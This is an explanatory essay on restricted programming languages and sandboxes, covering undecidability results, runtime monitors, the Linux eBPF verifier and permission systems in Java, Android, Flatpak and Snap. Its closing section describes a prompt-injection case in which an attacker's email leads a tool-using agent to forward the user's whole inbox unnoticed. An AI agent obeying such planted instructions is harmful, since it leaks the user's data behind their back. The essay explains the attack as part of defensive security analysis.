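When a program fails in a sandbox, a porting experiment cannot show whether a better sandbox would have let it work. WASI lacks memory mapping, for example, but WALI provides it without weakening WebAssembly's memory protection. A mathematical proof can sometimes settle the matter by showing that no design could avoid a particular drawback. Four such results for restricted languages concern checkers that examine a program before it runs, languages in which every program finishes, languages that lack a convenient feature, and monitors that watch a program while it runs.

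### A checker that never accepts an unsafe program

Suppose the maker of the picture converter lets people write add-ons in an ordinary programming language, with full access to the user's files. A checker must first confirm that each add-on can never delete the photo archive. No checker can finish every time, reject every unsafe add-on and also accept every safe one.

This follows from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable. In Hehner's modern statement, the problem is to write a program that takes the text of any program and an input, and determines whether that program would eventually finish on that input.

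Now take any program P that only computes, and any input for it, and build an add-on with two steps:

1. Run P on the input.
2. Delete the photo archive.

If P finishes, the add-on deletes the archive. If P runs forever, the add-on never reaches the second step and does no harm, so it is safe exactly when P never finishes. A checker that met all three of the maker's demands would solve the halting problem, because anyone could find out whether P finishes by building this add-on and submitting it. So a checker that always finishes and never accepts an unsafe add-on must reject some safe ones.

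P can be a short program. For example, it could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. If he was right, the add-on is harmless, but a checker could establish that only by settling the conjecture. Rejecting the add-on would be sensible, and users would lose nothing useful.

For any checker that never accepts an unsafe program, there is also a method for constructing a safe program that it rejects. The program is an add-on that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the add-on's own text, which programs can reproduce by a standard trick. The add-on deletes the archive if the checker accepts it and stops if the checker rejects it. Accepting the add-on would mean accepting an unsafe program, so the checker must reject it, and the add-on then does nothing. The maker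 could list this add-on as an exception, but that would create a new checker, and the same method would work on it.

Rice's theorem extends the result from deleting files to almost any other program behaviour. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. The theorem covers only behaviour, so a checker can still easily determine whether a program's text contains a delete instruction. Practical checkers rely on stricter tests of this sort, which reject an add-on that contains a delete instruction even if it never reaches it. Type-checking an AI agent's code before running it also rejects some code that would have behaved safely, though in more elaborate ways.

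A capability sandbox often doesn't need to predict anything. If the host supplies no function for deleting files, it can run the add-on without knowing whether P finishes, because the second step will fail. This is a large advantage, but some programs need the dangerous right for part of their work, such as an add-on that must delete its own temporary files from the archive's folder. Also, some programs run in places where an ordinary bug could do damage before the program calls any host function.

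### Languages in which every program finishes

The add-on's safety was hard to determine because P might run forever. A designer could try to avoid the difficulty by choosing a language without endless computations. Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), described one whose programs work on whole numbers and have only five kinds of instruction: copy a number, add one to a number, set a number to zero, begin a loop and end a loop. The number of repetitions is fixed when a loop begins. This program doubles X:

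```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, the loop runs five times and leaves 10, even though X grows as it runs. Every program in the language halts on every input. The language can still handle addition, multiplication, exponentiation and finding the hundredth prime, and Meyer and Ritchie noted that finding a function it cannot compute takes fairly careful analysis.

A guarantee that a program halts may have little practical value. Meyer and Ritchie showed that a program's length and the depth of its nested loops together set an upper limit on its running time. But this limit grows so fast that some programs with seven nested loops, given any input larger than two, would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way.

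Safety can be undecidable even in a language where every program is guaranteed to halt. If the language has a delete instruction, then for any program P we can write a program that reads a number n, simulates P for n steps, and deletes the archive if P has finished by then. This program always halts, and it is harmless for every n exactly when P never finishes, so deciding whether it is safe on all inputs is as hard as the halting problem.

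The price of guaranteed halting can be very long programs, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967. Take any language L in which every program halts and which can express at least simple functions on whole numbers. Then choose any computable rule g for how much longer programs may become, such as g(n) = 2ⁿ. Blum's size theorem states that L can compute some function for which

length of shortest program in L > g(length of shortest program in a general-purpose language)

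The proof builds such a function from a list of programs. For any length m, only finitely many programs in L have m characters or fewer, so they can be numbered from 1 to k. For each i from 1 to k, let f(i) be one more than the answer that program i gives on input i, and let f be zero for all larger inputs. No program on the list computes f, because program i gives a different answer from f on input i. Any program in L that computes f must therefore be longer than m. Such a program exists, since a program in L can store the values f(1) to f(k) in an enormous table.

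A program in a general-purpose language does not need the table, because it can generate the list, run program i on input i and add one. It always finishes because every program in L does. Suppose the code for this takes 10,000 characters, and let m be 2 to the power 20,000. Writing m this way takes only a few characters, so the whole program is barely longer than 10,000 characters. Every program in L that computes the same function has more characters than the observable universe has atoms.

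A similar argument shows that L cannot express its own interpreter, a program that runs any other program in L. If it could, L would also contain a program that runs program i on input i and adds one to the result. Given its own number as input, this program would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible. L therefore cannot be used for tasks that require running or testing arbitrary L programs.

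The function in the proof has no other use, but *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), an article on Blum's result, gives a more natural example, the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In a general-purpose language, a program can keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until one of them is zero. From 12 and 8 it gets 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, so the answer is 4. A reader can prove separately that this always stops, because the sum of the two numbers falls at every step. In Meyer and Ritchie's language, the programmer must put that reason into the code, for example by writing a loop that runs 12 + 8 = 20 times, although only the first three passes change the numbers.

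According to *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems*, the theorem rests on the idea that a language that guarantees halting requires every program to contain the proof that it halts, and some of those proofs are long. The article also describes keeping the proof alongside the program instead of inside it, so that it cannot slow the program down. Linux developers have recently proposed something similar.

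### Changing one line or the whole program

Blum's theorem compares languages by the length of their programs, but programmers usually mean something else when they call a language expressive. Felleisen (1991), in *On the expressive power of programming languages*, observed that the literature contained many informal claims about expressiveness but no framework for testing them. His definition depends on how much of a program must change when a feature is missing, rather than on which functions a language can compute, since any two general-purpose languages can compute the same ones.

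A language can already express a new feature if a fixed template can replace each use of the feature while the rest of the program stays unchanged. For example, "if not A, do B" can replace "unless A, do B" anywhere. If no template works, the feature adds expressive power, even if the language can't compute any new functions with it.

Assignment, the instruction that changes the value of an existing variable, is a feature of this kind. *CS 541 Lecture*, a set of teaching notes on Felleisen's paper, gives the example of a transaction manager that counts its transactions. With assignment, the manager increases a counter each time, and no other code has to refer to the counter. Without assignment, the manager has to return an updated version of itself after every transaction, and the caller must pass that version to whatever code makes the next one. A programmer who adds the counter late in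 a project without assignment may therefore have to edit almost every function.

One can prove that no cleverer template exists by comparing f(1) + f(1) with 2 × f(1). In a language with no assignment and no other side effects, the two are interchangeable in every program. Adding assignment lets f count its calls and return 1 the first time and 2 the second, so f(1) + f(1) equals 3 while 2 × f(1) equals 2.

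No template can replace assignment. If one could, we could take a program that uses such a counter to tell the two expressions apart and replace each assignment in it with the template. The two expressions contain no assignments, so they would not change. The result would be a program without assignment that tells them apart, and no such program exists.

The same proof shows how the restriction helps reviewers. In a language without assignment, a reviewer can replace f(1) + f(1) with 2 × f(1) without reading the code of f. If the language has assignment, the reviewer first has to read f and everything it depends on. Any new feature that takes an equivalence like this away from reviewers also gives programmers more expressive power in Felleisen's sense.

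Leaving out such a feature does not reduce coverage, because a permitted program still exists for every task. It may well reduce utility, since the author must find and carry out a larger rewrite. The Capsicum ports differed in a loosely similar way, in that developers could confine tcpdump by adding a few lines but had to split gzip into two processes that exchange messages. However, Felleisen's definition does not measure how hard the rewrite is. Passing a counter around a fifty-line program, for example, is a small nuisance.

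### What a monitor can enforce

A host can also let a program start and stop it when it is about to do something forbidden. Firewalls work this way, as do most of the protections in an operating system. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce if it observes only the steps of the current run and responds to a violation by ending the run. He found that any policy it can enforce must meet three conditions:

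- Each run complies or fails to comply by itself, regardless of what the program would have done in other runs.
- Once a run has violated the policy, nothing it does later can put that right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a bad beginning in the hope of a good ending.
- Every violation happens after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never reach the point at which to act.

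Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Ordinary access control is one. Another of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program the next time it tries to send a message.

A monitor cannot, however, enforce a rule that a shop must deliver whatever a customer has paid for. After the payment, it can prevent the shop's program from doing anything except deliver, but the program may simply stop. At no point has the program definitely broken the rule, because it could still deliver later.

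A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is violated at a clear moment, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later refined Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and gave exact conditions for when a policy is enforceable.

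Rules about information flow fail the first condition, and this matters most for programs that handle private data. Suppose a file contains a secret, either "yes" or "no", and consider two programs that read it:

| | If the secret is "yes" | If the secret is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | Sends "yes" | Sends "yes" |
| Program B | Sends "yes" | Sends "no" |

Program A sends the same message whatever the secret is, so it reveals nothing, while Program B reveals the secret. But when the secret is "yes", both programs can read the file, test the value and send "yes", in exactly the same steps. A monitor that observes only those steps must treat the programs alike, so if it stops B, it also stops A, which is a false rejection.

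The rule against sending after reading prevents a program from leaking the file by sending its contents, but it also stops a program that reads its settings and then checks for updates. Schneider acknowledged that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy, which may forbid harmless runs. At the extreme, a policy could prevent all leaks by forbidding every run.

Stopping more runs can even create a leak. A program that sends "yes" or "no" at random, regardless of the secret, reveals nothing about it. But if a monitor blocks every run in which the message does not match the secret, any message that gets through reveals the secret. This cannot happen with a safety property, because removing runs never causes a violation. Developers can therefore combine several monitors for safety properties without one undermining another.

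A mechanism can do better if it examines the program's text as well as its current run, since the text shows what would have happened in the other branch. Schneider excluded such mechanisms from his result. However, the undecidability argument applies to any mechanism that tries to predict a program's behaviour from its text. Practical systems usually use a simple rule instead, such as treating everything a program sends from inside a branch that depends on a secret as secret. That rule also stops program A, although its two branches do the same thing.

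### The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier

The best-documented example of a checker that refuses safe programs is the one Linux uses for eBPF. This system lets administrators load small programs into the running kernel to filter network traffic, record performance or change how the kernel schedules work. The programs can call only about 200 helper functions, which play much the same role as imports in WebAssembly. But a single bad memory access inside the kernel can crash the machine, so Linux checks each program before loading it.

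The developer writes the program in C or Rust, and a compiler translates it into eBPF instructions. The kernel's verifier then steps through these instructions along every possible path. For each value, it records whether the value is a pointer or a number and what range it may lie in. At each memory access, the verifier must show from these records that the pointer is valid and the access stays within bounds. It also checks that the program releases every lock it takes, does not use too much stack space, and terminates. Linux refuses the program if the verifier cannot confirm all of this before reaching its limit on instructions examined.

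*Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a proposed change to Linux, includes a short program that the verifier wrongly rejects. The program takes an arbitrary 32-bit number and copies the sign bit into every position, which leaves 0 or −1. It then clears certain bits, which leaves 0 or −134. If the result is negative, the program tests whether it equals −136, and reads an uninitialized register only if it does. That read can never happen, because the only possible negative result is −134. But the verifier tracks a range of values and which bits might be set, and −136 is consistent with both. It therefore follows the impossible branch, finds the faulty read and rejects the program.

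Undecidability does not explain this refusal. The program has a handful of instructions and no loop, so a checker could in principle try all 4.3 billion starting numbers and get the right answer. Larger programs have far too many possible inputs for that, and Sun described the reasoning involved as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The kernel has to decide quickly, using code that people can audit. The theorem guarantees that a checker for a general-purpose language must refuse some safe programs, but the eBPF verifier also refuses programs that could in principle be proved safe.

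In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of popular eBPF projects, including Cilium, Aya and Katran, for changes developers had made because of the verifier. They found 72 in which the original program had been safe. The table shows what the developers did. Its counts add up to 74, apparently because it includes two cases from other projects.

| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
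| Split a program into smaller ones or simplified it | 27 |
| Changed the source so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rearranged code to help the verifier keep track of values | 15 |
| Avoided a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote functions that the language already provided | 1 |

The most common workaround is to split a program into smaller parts, because the verifier limits how much it will examine. BMC, a program that answers requests to the data cache memcached from inside the kernel, needed only two parts by design, but its developers had to divide it into seven that passed intermediate results through shared storage. They also had to restrict how much data BMC could handle, so the workaround reduced its functionality as well as taking extra effort. Linux has since raised the limits.

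The compiler can also cause the verifier to reject a safe program. In Cilium, which manages networks, a program read a pointer from a field that the kernel declares as a 32-bit number. The compiler chose an instruction that copies 32 bits, so the verifier treated the result as an ordinary number and rejected its use as a pointer. The developers worked around this by writing that read in assembly language, which the compiler does not change. The rules of C could not have warned them, because the source was correct C, and the verifier's error message referred to registers that do not appear in the source.

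Jia and colleagues looked specifically for wrongful refusals, so their study does not show how common these are. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, started from a broader set of 936 candidate reports from Stack Overflow questions, GitHub issues, published fixes and the kernel's own tests. They rebuilt the programs for a recent kernel and reproduced 235 refusals. They attributed 191 of these to bugs in the program. In the other 44, or 19%, the source code was correct and the cause was the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

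Most of the refusals apparently prevented a real mistake, but the 19% may be too low. Zheng and colleagues counted a refusal as a program bug if the developer fixed it by changing the source code. Many of the workarounds that Jia and colleagues found also changed the source code, and those programs had been safe, so some of the 191 may have been safe too.

Unclear refusal messages from the verifier make rejected programs harder to repair. Zheng and colleagues found that 47% of refusals returned the same general error code, and that one common message covered nine different kinds of mistake. They then gave language models 75 refused programs to repair. Qwen3.6 27B, a fairly small model, repaired 22 on its first attempt with the verifier's own log, and 38 with a diagnosis that showed where the program had lost the property the verifier required. The verifier's rules were the same in both tests,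 so in many of the failures with the raw log, a permitted program existed but the model did not find it.

### Moving the check elsewhere

Developers have proposed several ways to reduce wrongful refusals, and each has a drawback. Sun's proposal keeps the verifier, but before refusing a program, the verifier sends the unresolved condition to a solver outside the kernel. The solver returns a proof, and the kernel checks it. The solver may have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the proof checker has only about 5,000, and the kernel does not need to trust the solver. For the program with −134, the proof had 715 steps. The proof accompanies the program, as *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* recommended for proofs of halting.

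With this change, Linux accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF in Linux, asked why the collection held about 1,500 files and noted that many of the failures were similar. Sun explained that many files came from the same source code, compiled with different settings, and that he had removed duplicates by comparing the verifier's logs. Even so, the result measures progress on known failures, some of them closely related. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, goes further and proposes that the kernel check a complete certificate for each program, including facts about its loops. His prototype so far handles only a subset of eBPF programs.

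Rex, a system by Jia and colleagues, removes the verifier. Developers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and Rex checks the rest while the extension runs. A timer ends any extension that takes too long, so nobody has to prove beforehand that it will finish. In Schneider's account, a time limit is a safety property, so the timer can enforce it as long as it can interrupt the extension. Rex cannot interrupt extensions that run inside hardware interrupts, and it does not support them.

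BMC took 326 lines in Rex, compared with 513 in its original form, and no longer needed splitting into seven programs. It also ran slightly faster, handling 1.98 million requests per second against 1.92 million. But using Rex means trusting the Rust compiler, which is much larger than the verifier, and an error that the verifier would have caught before loading may now stop an extension while it is running. The Rust compiler also rejects some safe programs, as any such checker must. Jia and colleagues did not count these, so their number is unknown. They argue that Rust programmers already know the compiler's rules and get error messages about their own source code, which is a reasonable argument that rejected programs take less effort to fix.

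The eBPF Foundation describes a compromise called ePass, which keeps the verifier and inserts a counter into programs whose loops are too complicated for the verifier. The counter stops a program if it executes too many instructions.

In *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025) argue that kernel extensions should be written in domain-specific languages, each designed for one kind of task, and that every valid program in such a language should compile to instructions the verifier accepts. They found that three existing languages were compatible with this aim. An author who uses a verifier-safe language would never see a refusal from the verifier. However, a count of refusals would no longer include any program that the verifier used to refuse and that the new language cannot express.

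### How often ordinary programs meet these limits

None of the four theorems shows how often the limit it proves matters in practice. Blum's theorem guarantees that at least one function needs an enormous program, even if nobody ever wants to compute that function. Meyer and Ritchie made the general point in 1967, using the example of compilers that improve the code they produce. They wrote that no compiler can find every possible improvement, but that this is "not much of an obstacle" to building one that improves large classes of common programs.

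The undecidability argument is compatible with any level of coverage. Suppose the picture converter's maker lists a finite number of intended tasks and, for each one, finds a program and establishes that it is safe. A checker could accept those programs and reject all others. It would always finish, never accept an unsafe program, and have complete coverage. But it would also reject almost every other safe program, so an author who has not seen the accepted programs would probably complete none of the tasks. A checker that rejects every program is also consistent with the theorem, and its coverage is zero.

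Real checkers fall between these two, at a point that depends on which programs people tend to write. The eBPF studies cannot show where that point is for Linux because they began with refusals and did not count the programs that Linux accepted at the first attempt, or those that developers gave up on without reporting a problem. For AI agents, researchers can give the same model the same tasks with and without a checker and count the rejections directly.

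## What deployed permission systems show

The eBPF studies started from programs that Linux had refused. Permission systems that people have used for years provide evidence about programs that work under a restriction, each with a list of the rights it holds. These lists show how close developers come to least privilege when they also have to finish a program. They are hard to interpret because a program may hold a right that its purpose requires, that only its implementation requires, or that the developer didn't take the time to narrow.

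### Java's Security Manager

For about 25 years, Java included the Security Manager, a system that could give different parts of one program different rights. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), which proposed retiring it, the Security Manager at first restricted applets from the web and let code on the user's machine do anything. From Java 1.2, it treated all code as untrusted. Whoever ran a program could write a policy file that granted specific permissions, such as reading one directory, to specific pieces of code.

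When a program tried to open a file, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the code in the chain of calls that led to the request. If the picture converter called a decoding library that tried to open a colour profile, both needed permission to read that file. This rule prevented a program from gaining access through a more trusted library, as in the confused deputy problem. But it also meant that the converter had to hold rights that only the library used.

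A library's author could avoid this by having Java check only the library's own permissions. Java's built-in libraries had to do this constantly. For example, when a program without permission to read files requested the local time, the time functions had to use their own permission to read a time zone file.

OpenJDK gave several reasons why few people used Java's Security Manager. A developer who only wanted to stop a program reading files outside one directory could not write just that rule, because a policy could grant permissions but not forbid anything. The developer had to list every permission the program needed, including those its libraries used internally, and there were few tools to help. Many developers instead granted `AllPermission`, which removes the protection. The checks were also slow, so Java left the Security Manager off by default.

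Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended starting from no access because mistakes would then be noticed quickly. Mistakes in Java permissions were noticed quickly, but the easiest fix was to grant every permission.

The restriction also made a lot of work for Java's maintainers. *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley's later proposal that disabled the Security Manager in JDK 24, counted over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to assert their own. The maintainers reviewed every change to these methods for the sake of a tiny number of applications. In their experience, most of those applications "blindly grant all permissions to their code".

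This testimony comes from people who wanted to stop maintaining the system, and they did not report how many applications they had examined. Some evidence supports their view. Java 17 and later versions printed a warning whenever a program enabled the Security Manager, and Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of it. Some developers did object. *Discuss JEP 411*, a campaign page, argued that most applications do not need everything Java can do, such as making network calls and compiling code on the fly, and that a configuration file could deny attackers the features an application does not need. Another developer wrote to the Java mailing list that he relied on the Security Manager to stop code from starting other programs. Operating-system sandboxes could replace it, but his application would then no longer run unchanged on every platform, and he had chosen Java for that portability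 20 years earlier. Bateman (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, suggested that he intercept the calls with an add-on to the Java runtime.

Mullan and Buckley recommended containers and operating-system sandboxes, which they considered easier to learn and which many more people use. These normally confine a whole program, so the converter and its decoding library would have the same rights.

Very few tasks seem to have been impossible under the Security Manager. A suitable policy existed for most programs, but finding it took more work than developers were willing to do. The design made this work harder than least privilege requires. If the converter could open the colour profile and pass the open file to the library, as in a capability system, the library would need no permission of its own.

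### Unused permissions on Android

Java developers could ignore the Security Manager, but Android developers had to deal with permissions in every application. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Each application declared a set of these, and the person installing it could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) measured how many applications declared permissions they did not use.

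The researchers first had to find out which Android functions required which permissions, since the documentation covered only 78. They called the functions automatically, logged the permission checks, and found 1,259 functions that required a permission. They then built Stowaway, a tool that reads an application's compiled code, works out the largest set of permissions the application could need, and compares this with what it declares. They studied 940 applications from October 2010, most of them among the most popular in the Android Market.

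Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 applications it analysed automatically, or 36%, as having unnecessary permissions. The researchers checked another 40 by hand and found that 3 of Stowaway's 42 warnings about them were wrong. Allowing for such errors, they estimated that about 30% of the applications whose code Stowaway could fully resolve had too many permissions. Of the overprivileged applications, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer.

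Many of the mistakes came from confusion. The permissions for checking the state of the network and of the Wi-Fi connection had similar names, so developers often requested both. Others copied wrong advice from message boards or left in a permission they had needed only for testing. Some may have deliberately requested extra permissions in advance, because Android did not automatically install updates that requested new ones.

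Android developers evidently tried harder than Java developers to request the right permissions, probably in large part because they had a shorter list to choose from and could not turn the permission system off.

The figure of about a third measures only one kind of excess, permissions that an application requests but its code does not use. If a torch application uploaded its user's contact list, Stowaway would count the permission to read contacts as necessary, because the code uses it. Stowaway also did not look for applications that lacked a permission they needed. *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) reports that a later tool, Droidtector, found 48% of its sample overprivileged. Droidtector used a different method, so the higher figure does not show that developers had become more careless.

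### The same applications in two Linux stores

Dunlap and colleagues' own study looked at errors in both directions. Flatpak and Snap are systems for distributing Linux desktop applications, each with its own sandbox. A package maintainer, often not the developer, writes each application's list of permissions. In September 2020 the researchers collected all 919 applications from the main Flatpak store and all 2,264 from the Snap store. They found 283 applications in both, which let them compare the permissions two maintainers had granted to the same program.

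Of these 283 applications, 27.6% had access to the host's whole file system in their Flatpak version, and another 14.1% had access to the user's entire home folder. Nearly all of these applications could write files as well as read them, so they could change settings files that cause commands to run outside the sandbox. About 42% of the Flatpaks could therefore escape.

Only 9.9% of the Snap versions had such broad access. These ran without any confinement, which the Snap store must approve by hand. Dunlap and colleagues thought this review was the likely reason for the lower figure. Snap also offers an intermediate permission, which covers everything in the home folder except hidden files, where most programs keep their settings. About 78% of confined Snaps had this permission. Excluding hidden files prevents the usual escape, but a malicious application could still read tax returns and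 photographs, which are not normally hidden.

Maintainers were much more careful about rights other than file access. For communication with other programs in the user's session, 42% of the Flatpaks had permissions for specific services, and 2% had access to all of them. For files, 34% had narrow permissions and 43% had broad ones. Policies also improved over time. About 30% of the applications had policy changes in the next ten months, and roughly nine in ten of the added permissions were narrow. For example, the Flatpak version of Signal, a messaging application, went from having access to the whole home folder to having access to a few standard folders.

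For some applications, only one of two versions could use files or the network. A tester installed both versions, tried their features, and removed permissions that seemed unnecessary to see whether anything broke. After excluding a few programs that would not run properly, Dunlap and colleagues attributed every difference to a mistake in one of the two versions.

| Right | Flatpak lacked it but needed it | Snap lacked it but needed it | Flatpak had it needlessly | Snap had it needlessly |
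|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Network | 9 | 0 | 5 | 37 |

The Snap of *Mr. Rescue*, a fire-fighting game, had permission to read the home folder but didn't need it. The tester removed the permission and the game still worked, including its record of past scores. By contrast, the Flatpak of KBlocks, another game, lacked the network access it needed to download new themes.

The 26 missing rights are a direct but small measure of lost usefulness. They are a minimum, because the comparison could not reveal mistakes that both maintainers had made. It also did not test whether a program with some file access could manage with less. For example, it counted the two policies for the drawing program Inkscape as consistent, although the Flatpak could reach the whole file system while the Snap worked with the home folder, removable drives and its own settings.

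### Choosing a file as a grant

File access is hard to restrict in advance because nobody knows which file the user will want. Inkscape needs only one drawing at a time, but it could be any drawing in any folder. A maintainer who writes the permission list before the program runs must either include every folder or accept that some drawings will not open.

Both Linux systems offer a way around this, called a portal. When the user clicks "Open" in the picture converter, the converter calls a trusted service outside the sandbox, which displays the file chooser. The user can browse all their folders in that window. When they select `cat.png`, the service gives the converter access to only that file. The converter can therefore work on any picture the user has without standing permission to read their folders.

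Choosing a file grants access to it, as it did when a double-click in Polaris opened one spreadsheet. The user has to choose a file anyway, so this takes no extra effort. But an approval prompt interrupts the user with a question about a decision the program has already made.

But the program's code must call the portal, and package maintainers who did not develop the program usually cannot change that code. For example, the Flatpak of NordPass, a password manager, had no file permissions, and its import feature opened an ordinary file chooser inside the sandbox, where users could not see their files. They had to move a file into the sandbox by hand before importing it. Many applications depend on a framework for such features, which can further delay adoption of the portal. Developers of Electron, the framework behind Slack and many other desktop applications, had been discussing a suitable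 file chooser for five years when Dunlap and colleagues wrote.

Similarly, an Android application that needed a photograph could ask the phone's camera application to take one. The user pressed the shutter, and the first application needed no camera permission. Felt and colleagues found that 81% of the applications that requested the camera permission unnecessarily were already using this safer method.

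Portals cannot replace every standing permission. A backup program has to read files while the user is asleep, and a web page saved to disk may need twenty images that the user did not select with it. Letting the user choose a whole folder solves some of these cases but grants broader access. File choosers also don't limit network access, and Flatpak and Snap each either allowed it completely or denied it. Even so, Dunlap and colleagues expected that many applications could give up their file permissions if their developers adopted the portal.

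### Missing programs and hasty grants

Although 27.6% of Flatpaks had access to the whole file system, the Snap versions of the same applications had much less access. A large part of that figure must therefore reflect the store's rules, the options it offers and its maintainers' habits, not how often least privilege is impractical. Dunlap and colleagues traced 15 of the 37 needless network permissions in Snaps to applications from one project, KDE, that all requested the same set of permissions, probably because somebody had copied a standard list.

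Other broad grants are needed, but only because of how the program currently works. An application without portal support needs access to the user's folders, but would no longer need it if a developer rewrote a few functions. The permission lists in the two stores don't distinguish this need from that of a backup program, which has to read everything.

As with software written for WASI, these figures leave out programs that could not work in the sandbox. A reader commenting on LWN's *Distributors entering Flatpakland* (2022) pointed out that Flatpak is meant only for desktop applications that need no special rights over the host, so it cannot install a system-wide VPN, which redirects all of a computer's network traffic. Dunlap and colleagues' sample was narrower still because it included only applications found in both stores.

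Stricter rules would make the permission lists look better by removing more programs. Another participant in the LWN discussion defended Flatpak's broad grants by listing the alternatives, which included offering a "grand selection of five GNOME apps" and shipping broken programs that would drive users away from Flatpak. The comment is an opinion, but permission counts do not show whether strict rules leave users with fewer programs or lead them to install ordinary packages, which run with all of the user's own access.

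### Contracts without loops

Android, Flatpak and Snap restrict how programs can act, while some smart contract languages restrict what programs can compute. A smart contract is a program that can hold money and pay it out. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, the largest such platform, most people write contracts in Solidity, which is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation. Some other platforms use languages without loops or recursion, in which a function calls itself, so every contract is certain to finish. *Dissecting Smart Contract Languages* (2023) found almost equal numbers of Turing-complete and non-Turing-complete languages.

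*Do Smart Contract Languages Need to Be Turing Complete?* (Jansen, Hdhili and colleagues, 2019) sorted 53,575 Ethereum contracts by the control flow they used. The last three rows of the table use results reported by HackerNoon, and the first row covers the remaining contracts.

| Control flow in the contract | Share of contracts |
|---|---|
| No loops or recursion | 64.7% |
| For-loops | 24.8% |
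| Recursion | 3.6% |
| Other control flow that usually requires a Turing-complete language | 6.9% |

Nearly two-thirds of the contracts would therefore work in a language without loops. Perhaps 93% would work if the language had loops of Meyer and Ritchie's kind, in which the number of repetitions is fixed at the start. The remaining 6.9% used a more powerful feature, but some may not have needed it. HackerNoon also quotes Ethereum's founding paper, in which Vitalik Buterin wrote that only one of the contracts his team had imagined needed a loop, and that 26 copies of a single line could replace it. He still thought that giving up Turing completeness was "far from a neat solution".

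Other studies found loops to be about as common. *Debugging Smart Contract's Business Logic Using Symbolic Model-Checking* (2018) found some form of iteration in 23% of 27,341 contracts. Mariano, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Demystifying Loops in Smart Contracts*, found at least one loop in roughly a fifth of 22,685 contracts, but in about four in five of those with 500 to 1,000 lines and almost every one above 1,000 lines.

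Small contracts dominate these counts partly because people copy them, and each copy is counted separately. *Code Cloning in Smart Contracts* (2020) found that 79.2% of the contracts with published source code were clones. Rautenberg and Rezabek (2022) added in *A Case Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* that contracts with loops may be more important than their number implies, because many simpler contracts may rely on them. Ethereum also charges a fee for computation and stops a contract when the payment runs out, so developers already had a reason to avoid loops. A language without loops could therefore probably do less of the work people want from contracts than the 64.7% figure implies.

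A small language without general loops can do much of what programmers use loops for. Mariano and colleagues found that a typical loop had a body of about two lines and that 88% of loops went through a collection, such as a list of account balances. Only 18% ran a number of times written into the program, so replacing a loop with repeated copies of its body would seldom work. They designed a small language, Consul, around three operations: change every item in a collection, combine the items into one value such as a total, and merge two collections item by item. Each operation stops at the end of the collection.

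Mariano and colleagues then had a program search for a Consul summary of each of 1,220 loops. It found one for at least 56% of them. Of these summaries, 81% matched the original loop exactly, which is a little under half of all the loops, and the rest captured only part of what the loop did. The search can miss summaries that exist, so Consul may be able to express more of the loops. However, its designers meant it for analysing contracts and did not ask anyone to write a contract in it.

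Removing loops also prevents less harm than its supporters sometimes suggest. HackerNoon blamed Solidity's Turing completeness for the theft from TheDAO, an investment fund run by a contract. But *Debugging Smart Contract's Business Logic Using Symbolic Model-Checking* notes that TheDAO's own code had no loops or recursion. The theft relied on one contract calling back into another before the first call had finished. A ban on loops inside a contract would not have prevented that, but a rule about which contracts may call each other could have.

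A ban on loops may not limit what a system can compute. *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine* (2018) proved that a blockchain whose language has no unbounded loops can still carry out any computation if each transaction does one step and leaves the result for the next. The series may never end, even though each transaction in it always finishes.

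## How restricted action languages for AI agents work

All the sandboxes described so far run programs that people wrote. When an AI agent acts through code, a language model writes a new program for each request, and often nobody reads it before it runs.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool-using agent as a loop. The user gives a language model a task, and the model replies with a tool call, which names a function such as `send_email` and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result as text, and the model chooses its next call. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or reaches a step limit. The agent can affect the outside world only through these calls, so the natural thing to restrict is its action language, the set of calls or programs it may use.

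In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. One item is to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails is from an attacker and contains text meant to make the agent forward the whole inbox, an attack known as prompt injection. If the attack works, the agent may still post the summary, so the user may notice nothing. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the problem to how language models take in text. The user's instructions and the attacker's email arrive in one stream, and nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of it and ignore them in another.

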